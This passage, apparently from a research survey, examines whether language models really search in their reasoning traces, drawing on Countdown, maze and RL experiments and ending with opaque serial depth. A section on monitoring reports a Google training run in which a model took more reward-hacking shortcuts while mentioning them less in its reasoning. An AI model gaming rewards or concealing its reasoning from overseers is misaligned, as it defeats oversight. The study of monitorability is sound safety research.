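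In chess, the model has to consider its opponent's replies. Schultz and colleagues tested a written search that does this, using the same 2.7-billion-parameter board-game model around which they had built an external tree search. They trained the model on minimax trees written as text. A minimax tree contains several moves, the best replies to each, and so on. Minimax rates each move by the outcome if both sides play as well as they can.

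The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each point and how many steps to look ahead. On 5,980 positions from existing games, the model wrote a search tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. Schultz and colleagues tested trees up to four moves wide and two steps deep, and the model played better with longer trees. In one example, the model initially rated a move to d6 highest. After exploring its three leading moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

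Schultz and colleagues call this internal search because it happens within a single call to the model, with no outside controller. That call still consists of many forward passes.

### When a program does part of the backtracking

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.2 models to recognise dead ends and left the rest of the search to a program. They trained the models on complete Countdown solutions and on partial solutions that ended with a wrong step and a special token meaning "backtrack". The training taught the models to flag wrong steps without teaching them to produce those steps.

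At test time, a program samples N continuations from the model. It keeps those without the backtrack token as candidates. It takes some of the others back one step and lets the model try again from there. Finally, it returns the candidate that the model itself considers most probable. These are the results for the model with one billion parameters, on targets that had appeared in training:

| Training data and method | Problems solved |
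|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, one answer | 28.60% |
| Backtracking data, one answer | 28.92% |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, no stepping back | 70.66% |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, one round of stepping back | 73.54% |

The backtracking data made almost no difference until the program acted on the token. Most of the gain came from sampling many continuations and dropping the flagged ones, and stepping back added only about three points. The system is closer to a generate-and-test loop in which the model checks its own output than to a search that the model conducts in its text. A model with three billion parameters did worse, at 64.12%, because it failed to reach the target more often, even though it calculated more accurately.

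*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a similar system in which the model names the node to return to and gives a reason. The program then replaces the failed branch in the context with a short summary. This saves space, but the finished text no longer contains the full search, so an overseer would need the program's logs to see everything the model tried.

A single long trace is also slow, because the model writes the branches one after another. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), the model learns to divide the search between a parent thread and child threads that run in parallel.

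### Backtracking compared with parallel sampling

In the Stream of Search experiment, the optimal-path model gave one three-step answer, while the search model could try many possibilities in up to 4,096 tokens. The search model's advantage might have come from having more attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, controlled for this by comparing the two kinds of model using the same amount of computation.

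Researchers trained two kinds of small models from scratch on Countdown (17 million parameters) and on hard Sudoku puzzles (38 million). The backtracking models learned from the traces of a depth-first search. The direct models learned only from the correct solutions in those traces, so both kinds saw the same number of solved problems. At test time, a backtracking model wrote one long trace, and a direct model sampled many short answers. With equal computation, the direct model could generate more tokens in total, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of a text's length.

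On 200 new Countdown problems, the direct model did better than the backtracking model at every level of computation, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown solution has three steps, so a random sample has a fair chance of getting them all right. The Sudoku puzzles started with only about 20 of their 81 cells filled, and a single mistake makes a direct answer wrong. These results fit the theorems on trace length, which show that many short attempts can be a poor substitute for one long chain of dependent steps.

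The comparison counts a problem as solved if any of the direct model's samples is correct, which requires an outside checker. Checking is trivial in both games, but parallel sampling would lose some of its advantage on problems where checking is difficult.

Qin and colleagues also found that training on the Countdown traces had limited the model to the search strategy in those traces. The backtracking model made many mistakes on the same problems where the depth-first search had made many before finding the answer. The direct model, which was trained without search traces, solved most of its problems within ten attempts, including many that had taken the depth-first search far longer. Making the backtracking model larger, up to 144 million parameters, did not help. The depth-first search had solved only 57% of its problems, and the model was already close to that limit. In Sudoku, where the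 source search solved nearly every puzzle, larger backtracking models performed better.

Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies improved the Countdown model somewhat, but it still did not beat the direct model. Shortening the traces helped more. Qin and colleagues removed the last step of each line of search and trained a new model on the shortened traces. It performed about as well as the direct model, and it solved every problem that the original backtracking model had solved and some others.

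The last step combines the two remaining numbers, which gives at most six possible results. A model that no longer writes these out has to judge from the two numbers alone whether any result is the target, so part of the search has moved from the text into the passes. The experiment does not show whether a pass either tries the combinations and compares the results with the target, or applies a learned mapping from pairs of numbers to a verdict. A per-pass certificate would depend on which of these the pass does, and the text does not show that.

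### Adding reinforcement learning

The backtracking model's disadvantage in Countdown shrank when Qin and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning. They used the same problems, but rewarded the model for results instead of training it to imitate traces. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the test problems, well above the 57% success rate of the depth-first search it had learned from. The set of problems it could solve with a given number of mistakes also became less similar to the set that depth-first search could solve with that many.

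The direct model improved only when it had a single attempt. The large gains for backtracking models are consistent with the theoretical results in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies how models learn to backtrack efficiently.

How much backtracking to teach before reinforcement learning depends on the task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, took models that had already trained on ordinary text and trained them on solutions with a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good state. They then applied reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc 1D, in which the model infers from examples a rule that changes one row of numbers into another. These are the final accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

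| Wrong turns per training example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

Backtracking examples did not help with the easiest task. Examples with one wrong turn worked best for Countdown, and examples with five worked best for Sudoku. The results were less stable in a smaller model, which solved 28.9% of the Sudoku puzzles after training with five wrong turns and none after training with one or ten. Reinforcement learning alone, without any backtracking examples, failed on Sudoku. The reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for putting the answer in the right format.

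### What a taught trace can prove

In the experiments where the model writes the whole search itself, no program stores the tree or chooses the next node, and the researchers know that the training data contained searches. The results therefore show that training on next-token prediction can produce a network that searches over many passes, whereas the theorems showed only that suitable weights exist. Researchers who examined only single passes of such a network could correctly find no search in any of them and still miss the search in its text.

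The training data alone does not show whether a model uses the text of a trace to produce its answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics*, using 30-by-30 mazes and traces in the same format as those of Lehnert and colleagues. They built a checker that replays a trace and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of A*. They also trained a model on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct route with the search from a different maze. They trained each model on 500,000 examples.

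| Training data | Correct routes | Share of correct routes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | (no trace) |
| Traces from the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on swapped traces wrote out searches unrelated to the maze it was solving, but still found slightly more routes than the model trained on proper traces. Its text could not have contained the search for its answer, so the network must have found the route in its internal computation. The experiment does not show why writing an irrelevant trace first helps so much. The extra passes may help in themselves, because later passes can use the internal results from earlier positions as well as the tokens.

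Even the model trained on proper traces did not always depend on them. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on shorter traces and tested it on mazes that required longer ones, only about half of its correct routes came after a valid trace. On another type of maze, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct routes with valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%, making the written search a worse guide to how the model reached its answers.

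Cai and colleagues also shuffled traces among problems, and found that reinforcement learning barely worked afterwards. They moved the answers along with the traces, so their model learned to give the answer to a different question. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Valmeekam and colleagues, who left the correct route with each maze.

This objection is weaker for Countdown. In the maze experiments, the model writes a trace and then a separate route, so the route need not depend on the trace. In Stream of Search, the solution is a branch of the trace, and a problem counts as solved only if the text contains that branch. The model could still have found the answer internally and written some dead ends first, as its training examples did. But Qin and colleagues found that it made more mistakes on problems that were hard for a depth-first search, which suggests that it had not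 already found the answer. Imitation of the training traces could also explain some of this pattern.

These experiments also cannot show that large models acquire search in the same way. Most of the models were small and trained from scratch on a single task, for which an algorithm could generate as many examples as needed. A general-purpose model is trained on text in which people describe their own mistakes and corrections, and it may develop its own way of searching when training rewards correct answers. When Cai and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without teaching the model to backtrack, it wrote solutions with no backtracking on most of the eight tasks. On Countdown it did backtrack, but often by redoing the whole calculation instead of returning to the step that had failed.

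### Training the written steps away

Once a model has learned to write out a search, its developer may want to shorten the search, because every token takes time and costs money. Lehnert and colleagues did this for Sokoban puzzles and called the resulting model Searchformer. They had the model write 32 different searches for each training puzzle. If the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution was shorter than the original trace, they trained the model on it. After three rounds, the searches that ended in optimal solutions were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. The share of puzzles that the model solved optimally also rose, from 90.8% to 93.7%.

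Yang and colleagues went further and removed the search from the output. They trained the model to directly write the correct solutions that their sampling and backtracking program had found, without the failed attempts. After one round, the accuracy of a single answer had risen by about 40 percentage points, close to that of the full search. After three rounds, it was higher than that of the full search. AlphaGo Zero's network had likewise learned from its own tree search.

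Reinforcement learning can have this effect without anyone collecting solutions. After reinforcement learning, the direct Countdown model that Qin and colleagues trained solved just over 40% of the test problems in one attempt. Before this training, the model could already solve those problems, but sometimes only after many of its 64 samples had failed. The training replaced this search over samples with a single answer. It also made the samples more alike, so drawing more of them no longer helped much.

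A reader cannot tell from a shorter trace or a direct answer what replaced the missing steps. The network may have learned an amortised policy that recognises good moves, or it may now compare some of the options inside a pass. A per-pass certificate from before this training would not be enough to determine which, because the training changes the weights that the inspector examined. The traces also provide less evidence than before, because they no longer include the candidates that the model once wrote down and rejected.

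## Whether reasoning models search in their traces, and whether the text does the work

The models in the previous experiments learned to search by training on text that an algorithm had written. Developers of large reasoning models also reward correct answers without prescribing how the model reaches them. The resulting traces often look like searches, in which the model tries an approach, identifies a mistake and starts again. Researchers can read the traces and count these steps, but to find out whether the answers depend on the text, they have to change something, such as a sentence in the trace, the network's internal vectors or the training data, and see whether the answers change too.

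### How rewards for correct answers lengthen the trace

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to see what a model would learn if nobody showed it how to reason. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company started from a base model, which had learned to continue text, and skipped the usual training on worked solutions. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer. A program rewarded each response for a correct answer and the right format, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

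For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm then gave response i, with reward rᵢ, an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training adjusted the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Leaving out the reward for format, suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58.

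The advantage applies to the whole response. If a correct response contains two failed attempts and a remark that the second cannot be right, training makes the attempts and the remark more probable along with the answer. Text that looks like a search therefore becomes more common if responses that contain it are correct more often.

Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest of five levels in another set of mathematics problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The responses also became steadily longer. In one example, the model writes "wait" partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, then goes back over its working from the beginning.

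DeepSeek's researchers counted occurrences of ten words they associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "retry" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. But longer responses contain more of most words, and the list includes "but" and "however", so the increase does not show that checking took up a larger share of the text.

The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. However, they also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so some of the surge may come from the model having more room to write.

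Word counts also don't show whether the model backtracks. After "wait", it may backtrack, meaning it returns to an earlier state and tries another option, or it may just repeat the same calculation.

### Which models learn to check and backtrack

The same rewards do not have this effect on every model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Both models started with low scores, but after about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

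Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four behaviours:

- verification, or checking intermediate results;
- backtracking;
- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into smaller ones;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides 75 when the target is 75.

Another language model labelled these behaviours in the traces. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked.

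This was only a correlation, so they tested it by changing the models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some versions of Llama on these solutions and others on solutions with no reasoning, or with meaningless placeholder tokens in its place.

| What Llama trained on first | Result after reinforcement learning |
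|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| No reasoning, or placeholder tokens | About 30–35% |
| Traces with all four behaviours | At least as good as Qwen |
| Similar traces that all ended in wrong solutions | As good as with correct solutions |

The placeholder traces had as many tokens as the real ones, so longer output alone does not explain the improvement. The result with wrong solutions suggests that Llama learned a way of working from the examples, then learned from the rewards to reach correct answers that way. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, while the other two faded.

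These examples all came from Countdown, the game used to test the models, so Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on mathematical web pages they had selected for the same behaviours. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. The evidence is still limited to small models and one game, but it is stronger than a word count because adding the behaviours changed how much the model later learned.

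### Whether the training adds ability

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen what already appears in a model's successful responses. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it gives a model any new ability or only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and the second never. Its average success rate in one attempt has risen from 2% to 40%, which makes it far more useful. But the base model had a 98% chance of solving each problem within 200 attempts, whereas the trained model can solve only the first.

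*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. The base models could already produce the traces that the trained models wrote, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training continued. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

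Distillation, which trains a model on the traces of a stronger one, could teach it new patterns of reasoning. This fits the Countdown results, where Llama needed examples written by Claude before reinforcement learning helped it much.

The formula for the advantage shows one source of the limit. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If each response has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains a correct response only about 0.16% of the time.

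A curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, could help with this. If practice on easier problems raised the chance of solving a hard problem to 5%, more than half of the groups would contain a correct response. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Moon and colleagues had dealt with a similar problem in Countdown by inserting correct steps into failed searches.

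Comparisons over many attempts can also overstate the base model's ability, because it may get credit for lucky guesses on problems it cannot solve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time.

A model can search in its trace whether or not its base model could already have written the same trace, because the trace may contain several candidates and a choice among them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer during training, whereas they should have become shorter if training had only made the shortest successful solutions more likely. Training favoured responses with more written work, although some of that work may have been redundant.

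### Wandering through the possibilities

A trace can contain many attempts and still be a poor search. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) treats a trace as a path through the possible states of a problem. It calls the path systematic if every step follows the rules of the problem, the path reaches a solution, and every state on it is necessary. A dead end counts as necessary because it rules something out, but going back to one that the model has already ruled out does not.

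Lu and colleagues use a simple model to show what happens without such a system. A problem requires d yes-or-no decisions, and m of the 2^d possible outcomes are solutions. A complete depth-first search always finds one. A wandering searcher sometimes overlooks a branch. If it keeps the branch that leads to a given solution with probability q at each decision, and has plenty of time, its chance of finding at least one solution is

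1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95, the formula gives these results:

| Decisions | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

This searcher would look nearly perfect on a test of problems with ten solutions and 20 decisions, but it would fail on most problems five times as deep. The formula assumes that the searcher loses each solution independently. Solutions on the same branch would be lost together, so the figures for ten solutions would be lower.

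Countdown with four numbers needs only three steps, so it is a weak test of whether a model searches systematically.

To examine real traces, Lu and colleagues chose eight tasks with standard solution procedures. These included the Game of 24, listing all the arrangements of a set of items, and finding prime factors. They instructed the models to write each step in a fixed format, so that a program could compare the trace with a correct one. The errors fell into three groups:

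- Invalid exploration, in which the model breaks the rules of the problem, skips part of the possibilities or backtracks to the wrong state.
- Unnecessary exploration, in which it revisits states or gets stuck in a loop.
- Evaluation errors, in which it miscalculates, uses outdated information or gives an answer that contradicts its trace.

In one Game of 24 with the numbers 2, 8, 12 and 13, a model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another model alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Lu and colleagues found no model that searched systematically across all problem types and sizes.

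One likely reason is that a search program keeps a list of the states it has visited, while a model has to find them in its own earlier text. The Stream of Search traces recorded each state explicitly, but a model writing in ordinary prose often leaves states out.

The test is demanding because a single repeated attempt makes a trace unsystematic, and most people's rough work would fail for the same reason. The required format may also have caused some of the errors. Unsystematic search is inefficient, but it still counts as search.

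Counting on this weakness to limit what a model can find would also be risky. If q rose from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of finding a single solution behind 50 decisions would rise from 8% to 61%. Lu and colleagues tested models from around early 2025, and newer ones may wander less.

Models tend to search too much on easy problems. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that models like OpenAI's o1 often write several rounds of solutions to simple mathematics problems, and some do so even for 2 + 3. Counting the attempts in such a trace would show a lot of search, but the later attempts cannot improve an answer that was already correct.

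### Changing a sentence and watching the answer

Researchers can rewrite parts of a trace to find out which ones affect the answer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues cut off a trace just before a chosen sentence and had the model write a new sentence and continue to an answer, repeating this 100 times for each sentence. They compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning. If the two sets of answers differed, the choice of sentence had affected the answer.

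Stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately would be simpler, but it would undervalue a sentence that proposes a useful calculation, because the benefit comes only after the model has done the calculation.

The sentences with the largest effects were usually those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered its approach. Sentences that carried out a calculation tended to matter less. One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The model was heading for that answer until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and count from there. This led it to the correct answer, 19. (The first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count.)

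This is good evidence that a model can carry out part of a search in its text. If the answer had already been fixed inside the network and the text only justified it, a different sentence should have had little effect. In the example, the model had one candidate answer, wrote a sentence that introduced another method, and ended with a different answer.

The experiment used problems the model solved only some of the time. On easier problems, where it gets the same answer almost every time, few sentences could have a large effect. Resampling also shows only that a sentence influences the answer, not that it gives the real reason for the model's next step.

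Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They collected the models' traces for 500 tasks and labelled the passages where the models backtracked. They then used the internal vectors for those passages to calculate a direction associated with backtracking. Adding this direction to a model's vectors made the model backtrack more often, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less.

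Backtracking in these models therefore has an identifiable internal cause, which an inspector could look for. But finding that cause would not show that the model searches within a single pass. The pass may only produce a word such as "wait" in response to signs of trouble in the text, just as rule D in the number game produces "back" after a difference that misses the target. The alternatives can still appear one after another in the text.

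Steering also doesn't show whether the backtracking is useful, since it can make a model write "wait" more often without improving its answers. Resampling is more informative than this experiment about whether the text contributes to the answer.

### When the content of the trace does not matter

The clearest evidence against taking traces at face value comes from Valmeekam and colleagues, who trained a maze-solving model on search traces from the wrong mazes. It did no worse than a model trained on the correct traces.

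In Countdown, by contrast, placeholder tokens gave Llama almost no benefit. The models' training helps explain the different results. The maze model trained on many examples of one narrow task, each with the correct route, so it could learn to find routes internally. Llama had to improve through its own attempts, which a row of placeholders doesn't contain.

The wrong solutions that Gandhi and colleagues used contained real attempts at the given problem that failed to reach the target, whereas the swapped maze traces had nothing to do with the maze. A wrong trace can teach a model how to search, so the model's success after training on such traces doesn't show that the text is irrelevant.

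In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without written steps on 500 school mathematics problems. Asking the model to work step by step raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 68.5%, but their measures of its internal activity barely changed. An index of reasoning depth rose from 0.513 to 0.523, and the number of "reasoning hops" stayed at 7.00. They conclude that written reasoning does not deepen the computation.

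The measures cannot support that conclusion. Sahoo and colleagues count a layer as a reasoning hop if the change in the size of the internal vectors there is in the top quarter of all such changes for that problem. A network with 28 layers has 27 changes, so it will have seven hops on every problem, whatever it is doing.

These measures also describe activity within a single pass, whereas written steps add passes. The chain of dependent steps can therefore become much longer while each pass looks the same as before.

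### When the text stops reporting the process

Even if a trace starts out as a fair record, training can change what the model writes without a matching change in what it does. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a mild example. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct answers but not for readability, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, making it hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. When it tested this reward on a smaller model, the traces stayed in one language, but performance on a programming benchmark fell slightly.

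Part of a search can also disappear from the text even when training does not reward readability. Early in its Countdown training, Qwen wrote out its checks in words, for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later, Gandhi and colleagues observed, it listed candidates without comment until it found a correct one, so the text no longer showed how each was evaluated.

The network still had to distinguish a correct result from a wrong one to stop at the right point. One pass can do this easily when it only requires comparing the result with a target. After the change, a reader can see what the model tried but has to infer why it rejected each attempt. Counting explicit verification would also suggest that the model had started to check less, when it may only have stopped writing its checks down.

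A training run at Google produced a more troubling change involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward through a shortcut that its designers did not intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. The estimate comes from a small existing run that did not contribute to any production model.

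| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Words associated with shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement, even though the solutions had got worse. If the features in the first row are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the number the model left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop therefore reflects a change in how much the model wrote about shortcuts more than in how many it mentioned.

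In a comparable run without this direct pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that the pressure caused the decline.

The evidence comes from one small run, and most shortcuts still appeared in the traces at the end. It also concerns shortcuts rather than search itself. But a shortcut is one of the options a model can choose when it works on a task, and if the trace no longer mentions the chosen option, a reader cannot reconstruct the choice from the text.

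Models also differ in how well they can control their traces. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model, so people relied on its traces without knowing how well it could control them. A high score gives less reason to assume that a model's text has to follow its computation, though it does not show that the model hides anything.

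### Where observation and intervention agree

The two kinds of evidence agree best on problems that the model cannot reliably solve on the first attempt. In Countdown, Qwen began to check and backtrack more as its accuracy rose, and adding those behaviours to Llama produced a similar improvement. In the mathematics problems of *Thought Anchors*, using a different sentence where the model appeared to change direction often changed the answer. Both results suggest that at least part of the search takes place in the trace.

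In other cases, the text does not match the model's computation. Counting backtracking phrases would overestimate search in the maze traces and the repeated solutions to easy problems, which look like searches although the answer depends on them little or not at all. It would underestimate search in Qwen's later traces and Google's training run, where the text showed less deliberation than before although the model was still checking its candidates or taking its shortcuts.

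In their study of wandering, Lu and colleagues show that the written searches are often incomplete and repetitive. When such a trace still ends in a correct answer, the search may have been good enough for an easy problem, or the network may have found the answer in some other way. They cannot tell which happened by comparing the trace with a correct one.

A more direct test would combine the methods by taking a trace from a problem with known states, changing the text so that a promising branch appears to have failed, and checking whether the model abandons that branch. If it does, the written evaluation guides the search. If the model returns to the branch, either it detected the error by checking again or it is relying on information that is not in the text.

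A per-pass certificate does not cover a search that depends on candidates and judgements written in the trace. If the text makes no difference to the result, the network must do the work internally. The certificate would then rule out a search within any one pass, but a search could in principle still spread over many passes, with later passes using the stored internal results of earlier ones. Neither the certificate nor the words of the trace would reveal such a search.

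## How much reasoning fits between two written tokens

A per-pass certificate rules out search only within a single forward pass, so its value depends on how much computation a pass can do. A pass that could barely add two numbers would not need to be inspected for search, but if a pass could do what takes a person an hour, a search inside it might produce a plan that never appears in the text. Some researchers calculate the longest chain of dependent operations that a network can run before it has to write something readable. Others prevent models from writing out any reasoning and measure how hard a task they can still do.

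### Counting the operations between readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) adapts circuit depth from complexity theory to gates that work on numbers instead of bits. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller one, or apply a function such as the exponential or ReLU to a single number. Each gate counts as one step, and the depth is again the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

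Since a gate takes at most two numbers, longer sums need several steps. To add four numbers, a circuit adds them in two pairs and then adds the two results. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

The paper's example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the hidden neurons then apply ReLU.

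| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, the network would do about a million multiplications instead of 24, but its depth would rise only to 25, because adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps.

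The computation a language model does to write an answer can be treated as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every token. Some nodes of this circuit can be read by a person. In an ordinary model, these are the tokens of the prompt and the output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path from one readable node to another that passes through no readable node in between. A model that writes 10,000 tokens can run a chain of operations 10,000 passes long, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, because every pass ends in a readable token.

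### Bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of Google's open Gemma 3 models, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
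| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text, T, has little effect on the number of steps. In 22 of the smallest model's 26 layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, so T affects only the other four layers. Doubling the text adds eight steps to a total of more than 4,000.

For transformers in general, opaque serial depth grows as O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T is again the number of tokens, and D is the length of the vector at each position. The O means that the depth is at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. Each layer adds up numbers across the entries of a vector, which takes about log D steps, and across the positions in the text, which takes about log T. The layers run one after another, so doubling L doubles the bound, while doubling D or T adds only a few steps per layer.

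These figures are upper bounds. The definition uses the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network within a size limit. Without that limit, a giant lookup table could make a deep computation look shallow. Nobody knows how to search through all possible circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in one circuit that works. The true depth can only be equal or lower. For Gemma 3 1B, their automatic calculator gives 5,728 and their hand calculation gives 4,490. Redwood Research later found a bound of 1,954 for the same model, partly by counting steps differently.

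### Fixing what counts as readable

The result also depends on which nodes count as readable. The two criteria mentioned earlier, that training pushed a step towards human language and put only limited pressure on it towards other ends, come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The second leaves people to decide how much reinforcement learning is too much. In its November 2026 version of the measure, Redwood Research replaced that judgement with more definite rules. A node counts as readable if:

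- the model first learned to produce its outputs from human-understandable material, which includes code and images as well as text;
- it outputs only tokens whose meanings come from that training;
- the developer has not changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.

Training also must not adjust the outputs as if they were continuous internal values. Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks none of these rules, even if it leaves the text garbled. Redwood wrote the rules this way so that a developer can work out the depth from a model's design before training it. As a result, a low depth doesn't guarantee an informative trace. In Google's training run, the model stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts, but that would not have changed its depth.

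Redwood's gates are also more powerful, because any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one step. A single gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. The small network above has only one input and one output, so one gate could compute all of it, and its depth would fall from 9 to 1. Depths can therefore be compared only if they are counted under the same rules. Redwood recommends that companies that keep their models' designs secret report each model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

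For a standard transformer, Redwood's measure is roughly

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed result. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. From past trends in open models and training budgets, Redwood projects that the depth of standard transformers will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

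Some of these steps contribute almost nothing to reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly rescaling a group of 16 numbers adds 12,200 steps over the model's 61 layers. This rescaling uses no learned parameters, and Redwood considers the resulting high step count a flaw in the definition.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

Depth limits what a pass could compute, but a trained model may achieve much less. Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Most of the tasks need only one pass, though a few call for longer answers. The researchers used estimates of how long each task takes a person, and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. Such a curve usually has the form

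P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P(t) is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how steeply the chance falls. The model's time horizon is h, the human time at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of three minutes and β = 1, for example, a model would solve 86% of 30-second tasks and 20% of 12-minute tasks.

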